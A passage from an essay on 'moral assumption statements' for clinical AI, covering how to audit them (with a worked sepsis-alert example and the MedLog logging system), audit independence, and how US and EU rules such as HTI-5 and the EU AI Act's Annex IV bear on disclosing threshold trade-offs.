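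The best reply to the objection is that a record can expose a disagreement without settling it. Two hospitals can read that the sepsis alert misses 140 cases a year because its threshold was set to limit false alerts, and one can accept this while the other asks for a lower threshold. They can hold different values as long as they agree on what the entry means. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* treats the "quiet propagation of hidden priorities" as the central risk of clinical AI, and on that view it is worth exposing a disagreement even if it is never resolved.

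Liedtke and Langanke argue for "minimally shared" standards, which those involved would keep under review, and they mention the four principles of medical ethics as one possible source of common ground. Most patients and clinicians could probably agree that somebody should be accountable for a threshold, even if they disagreed about where to set it.

The reply works less well for patients. A hospital that dislikes an entry can change the setting or buy another product, but a patient on the ward gets the same threshold as everyone else and may be too ill to read the statement or object to it. Disclosing the assumptions also does nothing for people whose values were left out because nobody asked them.

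A moral assumption statement fails altogether when the choice it records is indefensible. Suppose a hospital had granted the request to predict deaths within 24 hours. It could have filled in every field honestly: the choice to keep dying patients under observation, the alternative of admitting them, the number of deaths removed from its figures, its reason, and the name of the executive who approved it. The practice would still be wrong. Rejecting it requires at least a minimal standard and an authority who can refuse, which is the part of Liedtke and Langanke's scheme most likely to be left blank on a form. A hospital should therefore decide which uses it will refuse, and who can refuse them, before it receives its first supplier's statement.

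## Auditing the statement against the model in use

A statement that is accurate when a hospital signs it can be wrong a few months later because someone has changed a setting or the hospital is treating different patients. An audit compares the statement with the model as staff now use it. The auditor has to answer four questions and can settle only some of them by measurement.

| Question | Main evidence | Who can answer it |
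|---|---|---|
| Is the statement complete? | The software's settings; interviews with people the model affects | The auditor for missing settings; affected people for missing concerns |
| Is it true of the model? | The model's scores for patients with known outcomes | The auditor, from data |
| Is it still true where the model runs? | Recent scores, alerts and outcomes from the hospital's own wards | The auditor, from data |
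| Were the choices justified? | The recorded reasons; the views of those who bear the cost | People with a stake in the result |

Data can also help an auditor assess a justification. If a hospital justifies its threshold by saying that nurses can answer four alerts a day, the auditor can count how many they answer. But the auditor can't determine from data whether sparing nurses 830 false alerts is worth missing 40 more cases. An auditor who decided that question by themselves would be replacing the hospital's values with their own.

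An auditor can also partly check whether the statement is complete by confirming that it has a line for every setting in the alert's configuration that affects who gets an alert. The auditor cannot learn from the configuration, however, that nobody consulted rural patients.

### Same model, different hospital

A figure can be right for the developer's hospital and wrong for the buyer's, even if nobody has changed anything. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. They had trained it on images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and fixed the threshold at 0.62. On 400 other images from that hospital, half of them with fractures, the model had a sensitivity of 95.5%, wrongly flagged 0.5% of the hips without a fracture, and outperformed five radiologists.

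At Stanford, the same model at the same threshold caught 30 of 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75%. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have seen no problem, although Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged the drop in sensitivity large enough to make the model clinically unusable there. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4%, but also made the model wrongly flag about 12% of the hips without a fracture. The researchers chose that threshold after seeing the results, so Stanford would have to test it on new patients before relying on it.

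Time can have the same effect as distance. Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In March 2023 its laboratories switched to a new kit for a blood test that the model used as an input, and the results gradually shifted. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring system detected the change within months. In a simulation of the following 18 months, the uncorrected shift moved the predicted risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point for nearly 10% of patients. That is small, but the test was a minor input, and a similar change in a major one could have altered whom the nurses contacted.

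### Two frameworks to build on

Auditors do not have to invent a method. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure by which a company's own employees check a product before launch against the company's declared principles. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors review the product's purpose, the principles that apply and the people it could harm.
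2. Mapping: they list who built each part, interview them, and start a list of possible failures.
3. Artifact collection: they gather model cards, datasheets and design documents. If a document is missing, they may require the team to write it or write it themselves.
4. Testing: they try to make the product fail in the ways they have listed.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles and agree a plan of repairs with the developers.

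Everything goes into a design history file, an idea from medical device manufacturing, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an imaginary tool for detecting child abuse. Its false alerts could separate families that might have recovered, and its missed cases could leave a child injured or dead. They call the choice between these errors "a question about values", which an auditor cannot assess unless the organisation has stated its values.

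A moral assumption statement would make this kind of audit stricter, because a product can plainly fail a check against a specific claim such as "we catch 80% of cases and accept the false alerts that this causes". Almost any product can pass a check against a principle such as "safety and non-maleficence", and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the five stages to health care. Its main change is to divide the work between developers, who can retrain a model or alter its threshold, and users, who usually can't change the model but can add a human check, restrict its use or withdraw it. Before testing, the auditors rank each possible failure by severity, frequency and the chance that staff would notice it in time. In the hip fracture audit, which used only severity and frequency,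 the highest severity score was for failures that could injure or kill a patient, and the highest frequency score for those that could happen several times a day. Liu and colleagues warn against using the combined score as a pass mark, since it is meant only for deciding what to investigate first.

They also recommend reading the model's errors one by one. In the hip fracture audit, this exposed a weakness that the usual tables of results by age and sex had not shown. The model was wrong in three of the six cases with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, compared with 2.5% of cases overall. It also missed one badly displaced fracture that a person would easily have seen. Six cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they are enough for a hospital to know what to investigate next.

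### The procedure

An audit of a moral assumption statement can use most of these steps. It also needs to compare the priorities in the statement with those the settings imply, which neither framework includes as a separate step.

1. **Obtain the version and settings.** The auditor reads the model's version, threshold and muting rule from the live software, not from the statement, and asks for a list of every change since the signing date.
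2. **Recompute the stated effects on local data.** The auditor takes a run of recent patients and applies the statement's own definition of a case. Someone has to look for cases among the patients who triggered no alert, because otherwise the count will leave out the ones the model missed.
3. **Break the results down by group.** This covers the groups in the statement and any others that staff or patients raise. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* gives the example of a hospital testing a chest X-ray tool. If a group has too few cases for a stable estimate, the hospital records an evidence gap instead of assuming that the tool is safe for that group.
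4. **Compare stated with implied priorities.** For an alert, the auditor works out how many false alerts the current threshold accepts to catch one more case. For a language model, a test such as ValuePrism does this job, since Chandak and colleagues note that both models and doctors can act against the values they profess.
5. **Interview the named deciders.** The auditor asks whether they made the decision, which alternatives they saw, and whether they would sign the line again today. The auditor should speak separately to the staff who work with the model, who may know about changes that the deciders do not.
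6. **Report.** Each line of the statement gets a finding: confirmed, wrong, out of date, or impossible to check.
7. **Trigger a revision.** The report says who has to act on each finding and by when.

The hospital should agree on the triggers for action before the audit begins. Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues that trials should specify in advance the response to a gap between groups, such as changing the model, restricting its use, monitoring it more closely or not deploying it. Liu and colleagues describe a stricter rule, the hard stop, which requires a hospital to withdraw a tool as soon as its performance falls below an agreed minimum. Without a rule set in advance, people who have seen the results can find a reason to keep using the tool.

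### An audit of a sepsis alert

Suppose a second hospital bought the invented sepsis alert described earlier. The hospital admits 4,000 patients a year, about 200 of whom develop sepsis. Its statement gives a threshold of 25, a sensitivity of 80% and this reason: "We would rather check many false alerts than miss a case." The chief nursing officer signed it in January. In October, an auditor examines the last 1,000 admissions, 50 of them with sepsis, and finds that the alert flagged only 30 of the 50, or 60%.

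The shortfall could be bad luck, so the auditor calculates a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true sensitivities that fit the sample. Wilson's formula works well for small numbers. In it, p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the interval runs from 46% to 72%, which excludes the stated 80%. If the true sensitivity were 80%, only about one audit in a thousand would measure a sensitivity this low. If the model had flagged 6 of 10 cases, also 60%, the interval would have been 31% to 83%, and the auditor could not have concluded that the statement was wrong.

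The difference comes from the settings, where the live threshold is 40, not 25. The software stores every score, so the auditor can also work out what the alert would have done at 25.

| | Statement, threshold 25 | In use, threshold 40 | Stored scores at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged, of 50 | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) | 39 (78%) |
| False alerts, of 950 | 190 (20%) | 57 (6%) | 186 (20%) |

The statement therefore accurately describes the model but not how it is used on the wards. Retraining the model would not fix this, and complaining to the supplier would be unfair.

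The new threshold has also reversed the hospital's recorded priority. Based on the developer's counts, choosing a threshold of 25 means treating a missed case as at least 20.8 times as bad as a false alert, while keeping the threshold at 40 means treating a missed case as at most 8.3 times as bad.

In the interviews, the chief nursing officer says the threshold is still 25. A systems analyst explains that two ward managers asked for a higher one in July because night nurses could not keep up with the alarms. The analyst had permission to change the number and considered the change a technical adjustment. Nobody hid the change, but it was made without a decision from anyone with the authority to change the hospital's priorities. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* warns against leaving such matters to "ad hoc technical decisions" and recommends that hospitals explicitly assign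 responsibility for approving thresholds.

The auditor also checks the results by age. The alert flagged 23 of 35 patients with sepsis aged 65 or over (66%) and 7 of 15 younger ones (47%). The intervals are 49% to 79% and 25% to 70%, so the gap could be real or due to chance.

| Line in the statement | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 25; catches 80% of cases | True of the model. Out of date on the wards since July, when the threshold became 40 | Chief nursing officer to restore 25 within a week or sign a new line |
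| Reason: would rather check many false alerts than miss a case | The current setting implies the opposite priority | Ward nurses and patient council to advise on which priority the hospital should hold |
| One threshold for all ages | Too few cases under 65 to compare | Recount after a year, with about 60 younger cases |
| Who may change settings | No line in the statement | Add one, and remove the analyst's permission to change the threshold alone |

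The auditor should not assume that 25 is the right threshold, because the nurses may have known something that the signatories did not. If they were ignoring a third of the alarms at 25, the alert was helping far fewer than 80% of patients with sepsis, and the original line was too optimistic. Over a year, a threshold of 40 means about 40 more missed cases and 530 fewer false alerts than a threshold of 25. At 15 minutes an alert, the higher threshold saves about 143 hours of nursing time. The hospital can fund those hours, accept the missed cases, or settle on 30, as long as a named person makes the choice after seeing these figures.

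Even a careful audit can count a useful alert as a false one. If an alert leads a nurse to start antibiotics early, the patient may never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. Reading the records of patients who got antibiotics soon after an alert gives some idea of how often this happens.

### What other recent audits have found

Differences between groups under a single threshold are easy to find when someone checks for them. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a heart risk model built from Jordanian health records. At one fixed threshold, its sensitivity was 76% in women and 90% in men. Among people who were not at high risk, it wrongly flagged 20% of women and 51% of men. The researchers describe this as over-flagging men, but a woman could describe the same model as missing high-risk women more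 than twice as often as high-risk men. The researchers could check for differences only by sex because the source records did not include ethnicity or socioeconomic status.

Published studies rarely do even that much. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reports that only one of the studies it reviewed gave results by subgroup in the way it recommends, and none set a minimum for each group in advance. The paper proposes that a tool that misses the minimum for a group should not be used for that group, and that each hospital should name one person accountable for the audit. It also suggests tracking how often staff override alerts for different kinds of patient. In the sepsis example, that would show whether nurses had begun to dismiss alerts about younger patients.

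There is also the least guidance for the period after deployment, when an audit matters most. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* describes a 2024 review of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI, of which 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

All of this work tests models. Neither the hip fracture audit nor the Jordanian study compared a model with a signed record of the trade-offs behind it. There is no established example of an audit of a moral assumption statement, which is unsurprising because the statement is still only a proposal. The procedure above therefore relies on methods that have worked for related purposes, and nobody yet knows how long it would take or how often it would find a reversed priority.

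### MedLog

The sepsis audit was possible because the software had stored every score. Many hospitals keep no such record. MedLog, the logging system that Goldberg and colleagues recommend alongside their label, is an attempt to standardise these records. It creates a record with nine fields each time a model runs.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, server and an identifier for the record |
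| Model instance | The model and version, with links to its model card and datasheet |
| User identity | The person or program that ran the model |
| Target identity | The patient, or an item such as an insurance claim |
| Inputs | The data the model received, or a pointer to them |
| Internal artifacts | Optional details such as reasoning steps and estimates of uncertainty |
| Outputs | What the patient or clinician saw |
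| Outcomes | What staff did next and what happened to the patient, where the hospital can link them |
| User feedback | Ratings and comments |

These records show what the model did for each patient, whereas a model card describes the model before anyone uses it. They have no field for the alert threshold, but an auditor could infer it from the lowest score that raised an alert each week. In the sepsis example, that score would have risen from 25 to 40 in July, three months before the audit.

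Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places:

| Place | What the model does | Patients | Records | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern, Switzerland | Warns of heart, circulation or lung failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | 114 |
| Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam | Predicts worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 15 | 3,406 | 289 |
| San Diego, US | Reads patients' notes to complete reports on sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 | 89 |
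| New York, US | Predicts which patients will miss appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | 244 |

The most worrying finding came from Bern, where the model's average risk estimate for patients who would deteriorate within eight hours fell from 18% to 1% as their last laboratory result went from under two hours old to over 22. Because doctors order tests when they are concerned, the model had apparently learned to associate the lack of a recent test with lower risk. Earlier testing had suggested that this effect was minor, but it left out the periods with missing measurements. The falling score could have reassured a doctor when the patient most needed a new test.

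The Bern team also used its records to make a decision that would belong in a moral assumption statement. About 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, and they were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated. The team therefore stopped sending alarms to doctors during that hour. This seems sensible, but a patient whose decline goes unnoticed in that hour could be harmed, and someone still had to decide that fewer interruptions were worth that risk.

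In New York, the model did worst for evening appointments. It predicted that 32% of those patients would not come, but 59% did not. Evening appointments were less than 0.1% of the total, so the error did not show in the overall figures. Staff could use the predictions to double-book appointments or to call patients with reminders. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will not come, the patient may have to wait if the appointment is double-booked, but loses only a minute to a reminder call.

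The rule that triggers a record limits what an auditor can learn. In Bern, MedLog stored a prediction for every patient every five minutes, including low ones. In Vietnam, it stored a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. An auditor can use the Vietnam records to count false alerts, but not to count the deteriorating patients the model missed, and so can't check a stated sensitivity. In San Diego, the language model answered repeated questions consistently 95% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the answers were correct.

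These logs identify patients and show how individual doctors and nurses responded to each alert, so they need the same encryption and access controls as medical records. Staff may also fear that managers will use the logs to assign blame. Noori and colleagues suggest storing pointers to sensitive data instead of the data itself. They expect a hospital to produce gigabytes to terabytes of logs a day, and propose keeping everything during a trial or after an update and only a sample at other times. A sample of only high-risk records would be unsuitable for an audit because it would exclude the low scores, where the missed cases are.

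### Independence and access

The auditor's employer affects what an audit is likely to find. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that audits can become a way to manage its reputation. An outside auditor paid by the supplier may want to be hired again. A hospital has more reason to pay for an audit that exposes a faulty product than for one that exposes its own conduct. In the sepsis example, the fault lay with the hospital, so an auditor chosen and paid by its managers would have been under pressure to soften the main finding. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by sharing the cost and auditing one another.

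People with an interest in an audit's result are sometimes candid about it. Oakden-Rayner audited the hip fracture model after helping to develop it, and still published its failures. An Epic Systems employee co-wrote the MedLog paper, which reports weak results for Epic's own appointment model. But someone chose to publish these findings, and unpublished audits may look different.

Liu and colleagues leave open who should conduct audits. The work takes clinical and computing skills that few people combine, and they would prefer developers, hospitals and users to do it together. A joint audit makes information easier to get, but it involves both organisations that signed the statement, so it should also include someone who did not sign it, such as a patient representative or a nurse from another hospital. Whoever pays, the auditor should fix the sample, the measures and the pass mark before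 seeing any results. The payer should be able to correct factual errors in the report but not remove findings.

Suppliers commonly treat a model's code, parameters and training data as trade secrets, but Liu and colleagues argue that auditors can get most of the benefit of access through a black box audit, in which they submit new cases and examine the outputs. They give training data a low priority because a model's errors on those data have little to do with its errors in use, but they see no good reason for a developer to withhold a datasheet.

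The statement for the first hospital's sepsis alert shows where this approach stops working.

| Claim in the statement | Can an auditor check it without the model's internals? |
|---|---|
| The alert catches 72% of cases at a threshold of 30 | Yes, from scores and outcomes |
| It catches 74% of cases from age 65 and 67% under 65 | Yes, with enough cases in each group |
| The developer's definition of sepsis finds 86 of 100 confirmed cases, and billing codes find 62 | Yes, if doctors review local records and apply both definitions |
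| The complex model catches 30 more cases than a simple points score | Only if the developer supplies the points score or runs it |
| The training data came from four city hospitals | No; the auditor needs the developer's records |
| A full review of records by doctors cost too much | No; the auditor needs budgets and interviews |

Black box tests work well for the option the developer chose but poorly for the ones it rejected, which exist only in its files. A supplier that wants to protect a rejected model could run it on the hospital's patient data and hand over only the counts. The auditor would still have to trust the supplier to run the right model, and the audit report should say so.

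Some tests require access to the model's internals. *Toward universal representations of the living* suggests one for imaging models, which can learn to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray and use it as a clue to the diagnosis. The auditor trains a second, simpler model to predict the hospital from the first model's internal summary of each image. If the predictions are accurate, the first model may be relying on where the patient was and not on the disease. A hospital without that access can get a partial answer by comparing error rates between its own sites and scanners.

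A hospital gets most of the access it needs by negotiating before it buys, whatever the law lets it demand later. The contract should let the hospital submit test patients, export every score (including those that raise no alert), and see a dated list of changes to the model. It should also require the supplier to mark anything it withholds as "not disclosed", so that readers of the audit report don't mistake an unchecked line for a confirmed one.

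## Who can require a statement and what disclosure achieves

No regulator or accrediting body requires a moral assumption statement, so a hospital that wants one has to make it a condition of purchase. Several bodies do ask for documents that contain some of the same information. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Body or law | What it asks for | Who can read the result | What a moral assumption statement would add |
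|---|---|---|---|
| ONC's source attributes rule | 31 items about each predictive tool, until 28 December 2026 | Authorised users at the hospital | The threshold, the rejected alternatives and who decided |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Evidence that a device is safe and works, and records of its design | The FDA; the public gets a summary | Reasons for trade-offs, in a form that buyers can read |
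| US nondiscrimination rule | Reasonable efforts by hospitals to find and reduce discrimination by their tools | Federal investigators | Trade-offs that do not involve a protected group |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary policies for choosing and monitoring AI | The hospital | The developer's reasons |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | A technical file with design choices, assumptions and some trade-offs | Authorities and certifying bodies | Who decided, the hospital's own choices, and wider access |

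### The end of the source attributes rule

The source attributes come from HTI-1, a rule that ONC finalized in late 2023 and that began to apply to predictive tools in January 2025. ONC explains that the rule covers the tools a records company supplies, even if another company developed them. Records companies must also identify and reduce the tools' risks.

In December 2025, less than a year after these duties began, ONC proposed to end them in a new rule called HTI-5. ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, describes a plan to "fully remove" what it calls the model card requirements. The proposal would have cut 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying records software. The final version, released on 26 October 2026, cuts only 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It still removes the model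 card requirements.

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule ends the duties to display source attributes, manage the tools' risks, and keep both up to date. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few provisions following on 1 January. The source attributes therefore remain compulsory for only a few more weeks.

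Before that date, a hospital should save a copy of the attributes for every tool it uses. It should also ask its records company whether the editable fields will remain. Hospitals that had planned to record their own thresholds there can no longer count on the certification rules to preserve those fields.

### The arguments over removal

ONC gave two reasons in the proposal, which Healthcare Dive (2025) quotes. It said it had "no publicly available evidence" that the rule had improved care, for example by driving out untested algorithms or leading hospitals to test tools on their own data. It also doubted that transparency would bring the savings and benefits it had once expected. The law firm Reed Smith notes that ONC also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, a political reason that does not depend on how well the rule worked.

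By the time of the final rule, the argument had become more specific. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises it as the claims that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some replied that clinicians had never been the main readers. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion article by a company founder, makes the same case, arguing that purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees needed a standard set of facts to compare suppliers and check tools already in use. Without it, each hospital has to devise its own questions for every algorithm. The article suggests keeping the attributes but publishing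 them in a versioned format that software can read, so that hospitals, insurers and accreditors can check them continuously.

ONC's observation about clinicians is a good reason to take the cards off the bedside screen, but a much weaker reason to let suppliers withhold the same facts from a purchasing committee. The lack of published evidence is unsurprising because the rule had been in force for less than a year and hospitals seldom publish their reasons for rejecting a product. However, neither Nonalgorithmic nor The Regulatory Review, which both defend the rule, gives an example of a committee that rejected or changed a tool because of its source attributes.

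The estimated savings do not settle the argument. Pennic reports savings of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, for the whole rule, and the model cards' share is unclear. The total is slightly more than the $1.53 billion that ONC expected from the proposal, even though the proposal would have removed 20 more criteria. Either those 20 criteria cost very little or the method of estimation changed.

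The 31 items never included the threshold, the rejected alternatives or the decision-maker, so losing them is a limited setback for someone who wants a moral assumption statement. Hospitals still lose factual background that would have made a supplier's statement easier to check, such as who funded a tool and which patients its developer tested it on.

### Device review, discrimination and accreditation

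The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. According to The Regulatory Review, it had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of those it cleared. The most common route to market is the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and files a public summary of the evidence. The Regulatory Review cites a 2025 analysis which found that most of these summaries lacked details of the study's design, size and patients. If a buyer cannot find out how many patients were in the study, they are unlikely to find out why the company chose its threshold.

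The company's own files probably contain more of the answer. Device makers must keep records of how a design developed, including their design reviews and who took part in them. FDA inspectors can ask to see these records, but hospitals have no right to. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance with an example model card for AI-enabled devices, but the card mainly covers use, performance and limits.

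Many tools inside records software are not regulated as medical devices, because US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, in particular where clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves. Nonalgorithmic points out that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for those tools. It requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. But the developer holds most of the facts a hospital needs to do this, and from 28 December will no longer have to supply them through the records software.

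The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, could do more than any other private body to make statements routine. In September 2025 it published guidance with CHAI on the responsible use of AI, covering governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. A hospital that followed the guidance would have a committee able to read a moral assumption statement and a process for acting on one. But the guidance is voluntary, and it deals much more with how hospitals manage their tools than with why developers built them as they did. If the Joint Commission made a threshold entry a condition of accreditation, suppliers would have to provide the counts behind it or lose most of their customers.

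### Annex IV of the EU AI Act

The closest legal equivalent to a statement is in Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act, which lists the contents of the technical file for a high-risk system. The file must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", the main classification choices, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". It must also record decisions about "any possible trade-off", but only in the technical solutions a developer adopted to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

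For the invented sepsis alert described earlier, the file would have to cover the developer's target, the reason for it, and the choice between a complex model and a simple points score, since that choice affects both accuracy and a nurse's ability to oversee the alert. If a hospital raised the threshold because its board would not pay for more nursing time, the file would not have to cover that decision, because the hospital made it rather than the developer. This part of Annex IV also does not require the name of whoever made each decision.

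Access to the file is a more serious limitation. The developer keeps it for ten years and gives it to national authorities on request. If the system is a medical device that needs outside certification, the certifying body also reads the file. Hospitals receive instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but the Act does not entitle them, their patients or the public to the explanation of trade-offs. Once the file exists, a hospital can still ask for the relevant paragraphs as a condition of purchase. This could also help American hospitals, since many suppliers sell in both Europe and the United States.

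The timetable has changed. An amendment in force since July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to two different dates:

- 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product or is itself one. This is the date for medical devices, provided that device law requires an outside body to certify them, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.
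- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately. One of these is triage of patients in emergency care, so the maker of a triage tool that is also a medical device would be safer planning for the earlier date.

In general, the duties apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore be using a device with no Annex IV file well after 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed revising device law to remove medical devices from the direct scope of most of these duties, so developers should not treat the 2028 date as final.

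### What each reader would do with a statement

Statements are most useful to a purchasing committee because the committee can still refuse the product. Suppose two suppliers offer sepsis alerts that each catch 80% of cases. One supplier's statement lists 1,900 false alerts for every 10,000 admissions. The other's lists 1,400 but discloses that nobody tested the model outside large city hospitals. A rural hospital might reasonably prefer the first product, or ask for a trial of the second. Without the statements, the committee would have only the sensitivity figures to compare, and those are the same for both products.

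The committee also writes the contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 source attributes a contract term and requesting them again with every model update. It also advises hospitals to record alerts that staff override, outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. The contract should also require a statement at purchase and with every update, since a supplier that provides one only at the time of sale has no duty to correct it.

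A clinician on a night shift will not read a seven-line table, and probably should not. The one fact that changes how to respond is more useful at the bedside. For the invented alert, staff training should include the sentence "A patient may have sepsis even without an alert, because the alert misses more than a quarter of cases." Even this may not be enough under pressure. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, cite a study in which pathologists who were short of time abandoned their own correct assessments and accepted wrong suggestions from an AI tool.

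The value of a statement to patients depends on whether they can choose to use the tool. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) contrasts a mental health chatbot with a sepsis alert. A patient can decide whether to talk to the chatbot, which screens for depression before they book a therapy appointment, and could use a statement to make that decision. The sepsis alert is built into the hospital's records, and neither the patient nor the clinician can usually opt out.

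After an injury, patients need to know what happened. Under the UK's duty of candour, healthcare providers must tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise, and give an account of the known facts. Ibrahim and Hudson imagine a 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department tired, unwell and mildly confused. A triage model rates her as low risk, so senior staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. She had been taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and the model relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. The hospital cannot explain why the model gave little weight to her confusion, and the supplier refuses to reveal how the model weighs each sign.

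Ibrahim and Hudson argue that a meaningful explanation would contain the clinical features that drove the result, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's known error rates for patients like her. A moral assumption statement describes choices that apply to every patient, so it could not supply the first two. It could help with the third if the developer had listed the groups it checked, since readers could then have seen before she arrived that patients on beta-blockers were not among them. She could also learn from the statement who had accepted a certain number of missed cases, and in return for what, which Ibrahim and Hudson do not include in their list.

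A court would read the same lines as evidence of what each party knew. Ibrahim and Hudson cite a legal analysis which found that opaque algorithms make it hard to tell whether the user was careless or the software was defective. Separate signatures would at least show a judge which decisions the developer controlled and which the hospital did.

### Evidence that documentation changes decisions

There is little direct evidence of what disclosure achieves. ONC had none to report when it proposed to repeal the source attributes. It later found that clinicians rarely opened the cards, but this does not show whether the attributes affected decisions, because a committee could have used them to reject ten products without any clinician opening a card, or could have filed them unread.

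The indirect evidence is mixed. *What's documented in AI?* found that model cards have a moderate effect on downloads, but downloads don't show whether the cards affect decisions about patients. Health care prices offer a closer comparison, because US rules have required insurers to disclose them for several years. Georgetown CHIR's *Taking Stock Of Proposed Updates To Health Plan Price Transparency Rules* reports that regulators are still concentrating on getting the data to people who could use them, and that "the jury is still out" on whether disclosure will increase competition or hold prices down. Disclosing ethical trade-offs should be harder to turn into pressure on suppliers than disclosing prices, because most buyers want a lower price, but they disagree about which side of a trade-off matters more.

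Outsiders with data have played a large part where disclosure has led to changes in clinical algorithms, as with the American spending score and the UK liver score. A written entry would have shown critics of either score where to look, but they would still have needed the data and a reason to examine them.

WISeR, Medicare's six-state trial of AI in prior authorisation (approving treatment before paying for it), shows what an inspector can find. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers, over problems such as late decisions and denials that appeared to be wrong. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the other 38% and approved more than half of them, which raised the approval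 rate to 84%.

That figure is not an error rate, because the AI would not necessarily have denied every request it did not approve. But no model card could have included it, because it counts what happened after the tool was in use. The suppliers also earn part of their fee from savings on denied requests. Nonalgorithmic considers this the sort of fact that the source attributes existed to reveal, but that is doubtful, because the funding item covered who paid to develop a tool, and the problem in WISeR is how the supplier earns money from each decision. The "reason" field in a moral assumption statement should cover both.

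### Disclosure in place of standards

The most serious criticism of disclosure, made by Spector-Bagdady and London, is that it can excuse a poor tool instead of improving it. They start from informed consent, which can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, such as cutting someone open. But consent does this only for choices that properly belong to the patient. The accuracy, safety and fairness of a hospital's equipment affect everyone treated there, so the hospital has to ensure them whatever any individual agrees to. A doctor who has good reason to think a tool is faulty therefore cannot make its use acceptable by telling the patient.

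They accept that the law may require disclosure, citing the legal scholar Cohen's view that the duty to disclose AI is probably strongest when the doctor lacks good grounds for trusting its advice. A reasonable patient would want to know. But they think the right response to such a tool is to stop using it.

A hospital could misuse a moral assumption statement much as it could misuse a consent form, by buying a weak alert, describing the weakness honestly, and treating the signature as permission. To prevent this, the committee should test the tool against a minimum standard and read the statement only if the tool passes. For consent, Spector-Bagdady and London similarly propose establishing safety, effectiveness and fairness before asking which choices belong to patients.

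The two steps cannot be entirely separate, because setting a minimum standard also involves a trade-off. A hospital that refuses any sepsis alert with a sensitivity below 70% has decided that missing up to 30 of every 100 cases is tolerable, perhaps because a stricter rule would leave it with no alert at all. The standard needs an entry explaining that choice.

Spector-Bagdady and London also call it misguided to assume that patients can assess a tool's deficiencies or do anything about them. Consent forms are already so long that patients rarely read or understand them, and a patient who objects to a form can usually only sign it or go elsewhere. Adding a moral assumption statement to those forms would achieve nothing. This argument is convincing against handing statements to patients at admission, but weaker against publishing them. A patient council cannot speak for every patient, but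 it has time to read a statement, can ask for help with the figures, and can object before the hospital signs.

### Cost and legal risk

Health records companies have long complained about the work that transparency rules create. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* describes their concerns about the scope of the AI requirements and the tight deadlines. After the final version of HTI-5 appeared, the EHR Association (2026), which represents these companies, said several of the changes would benefit developers and healthcare providers, though it did not mention model cards.

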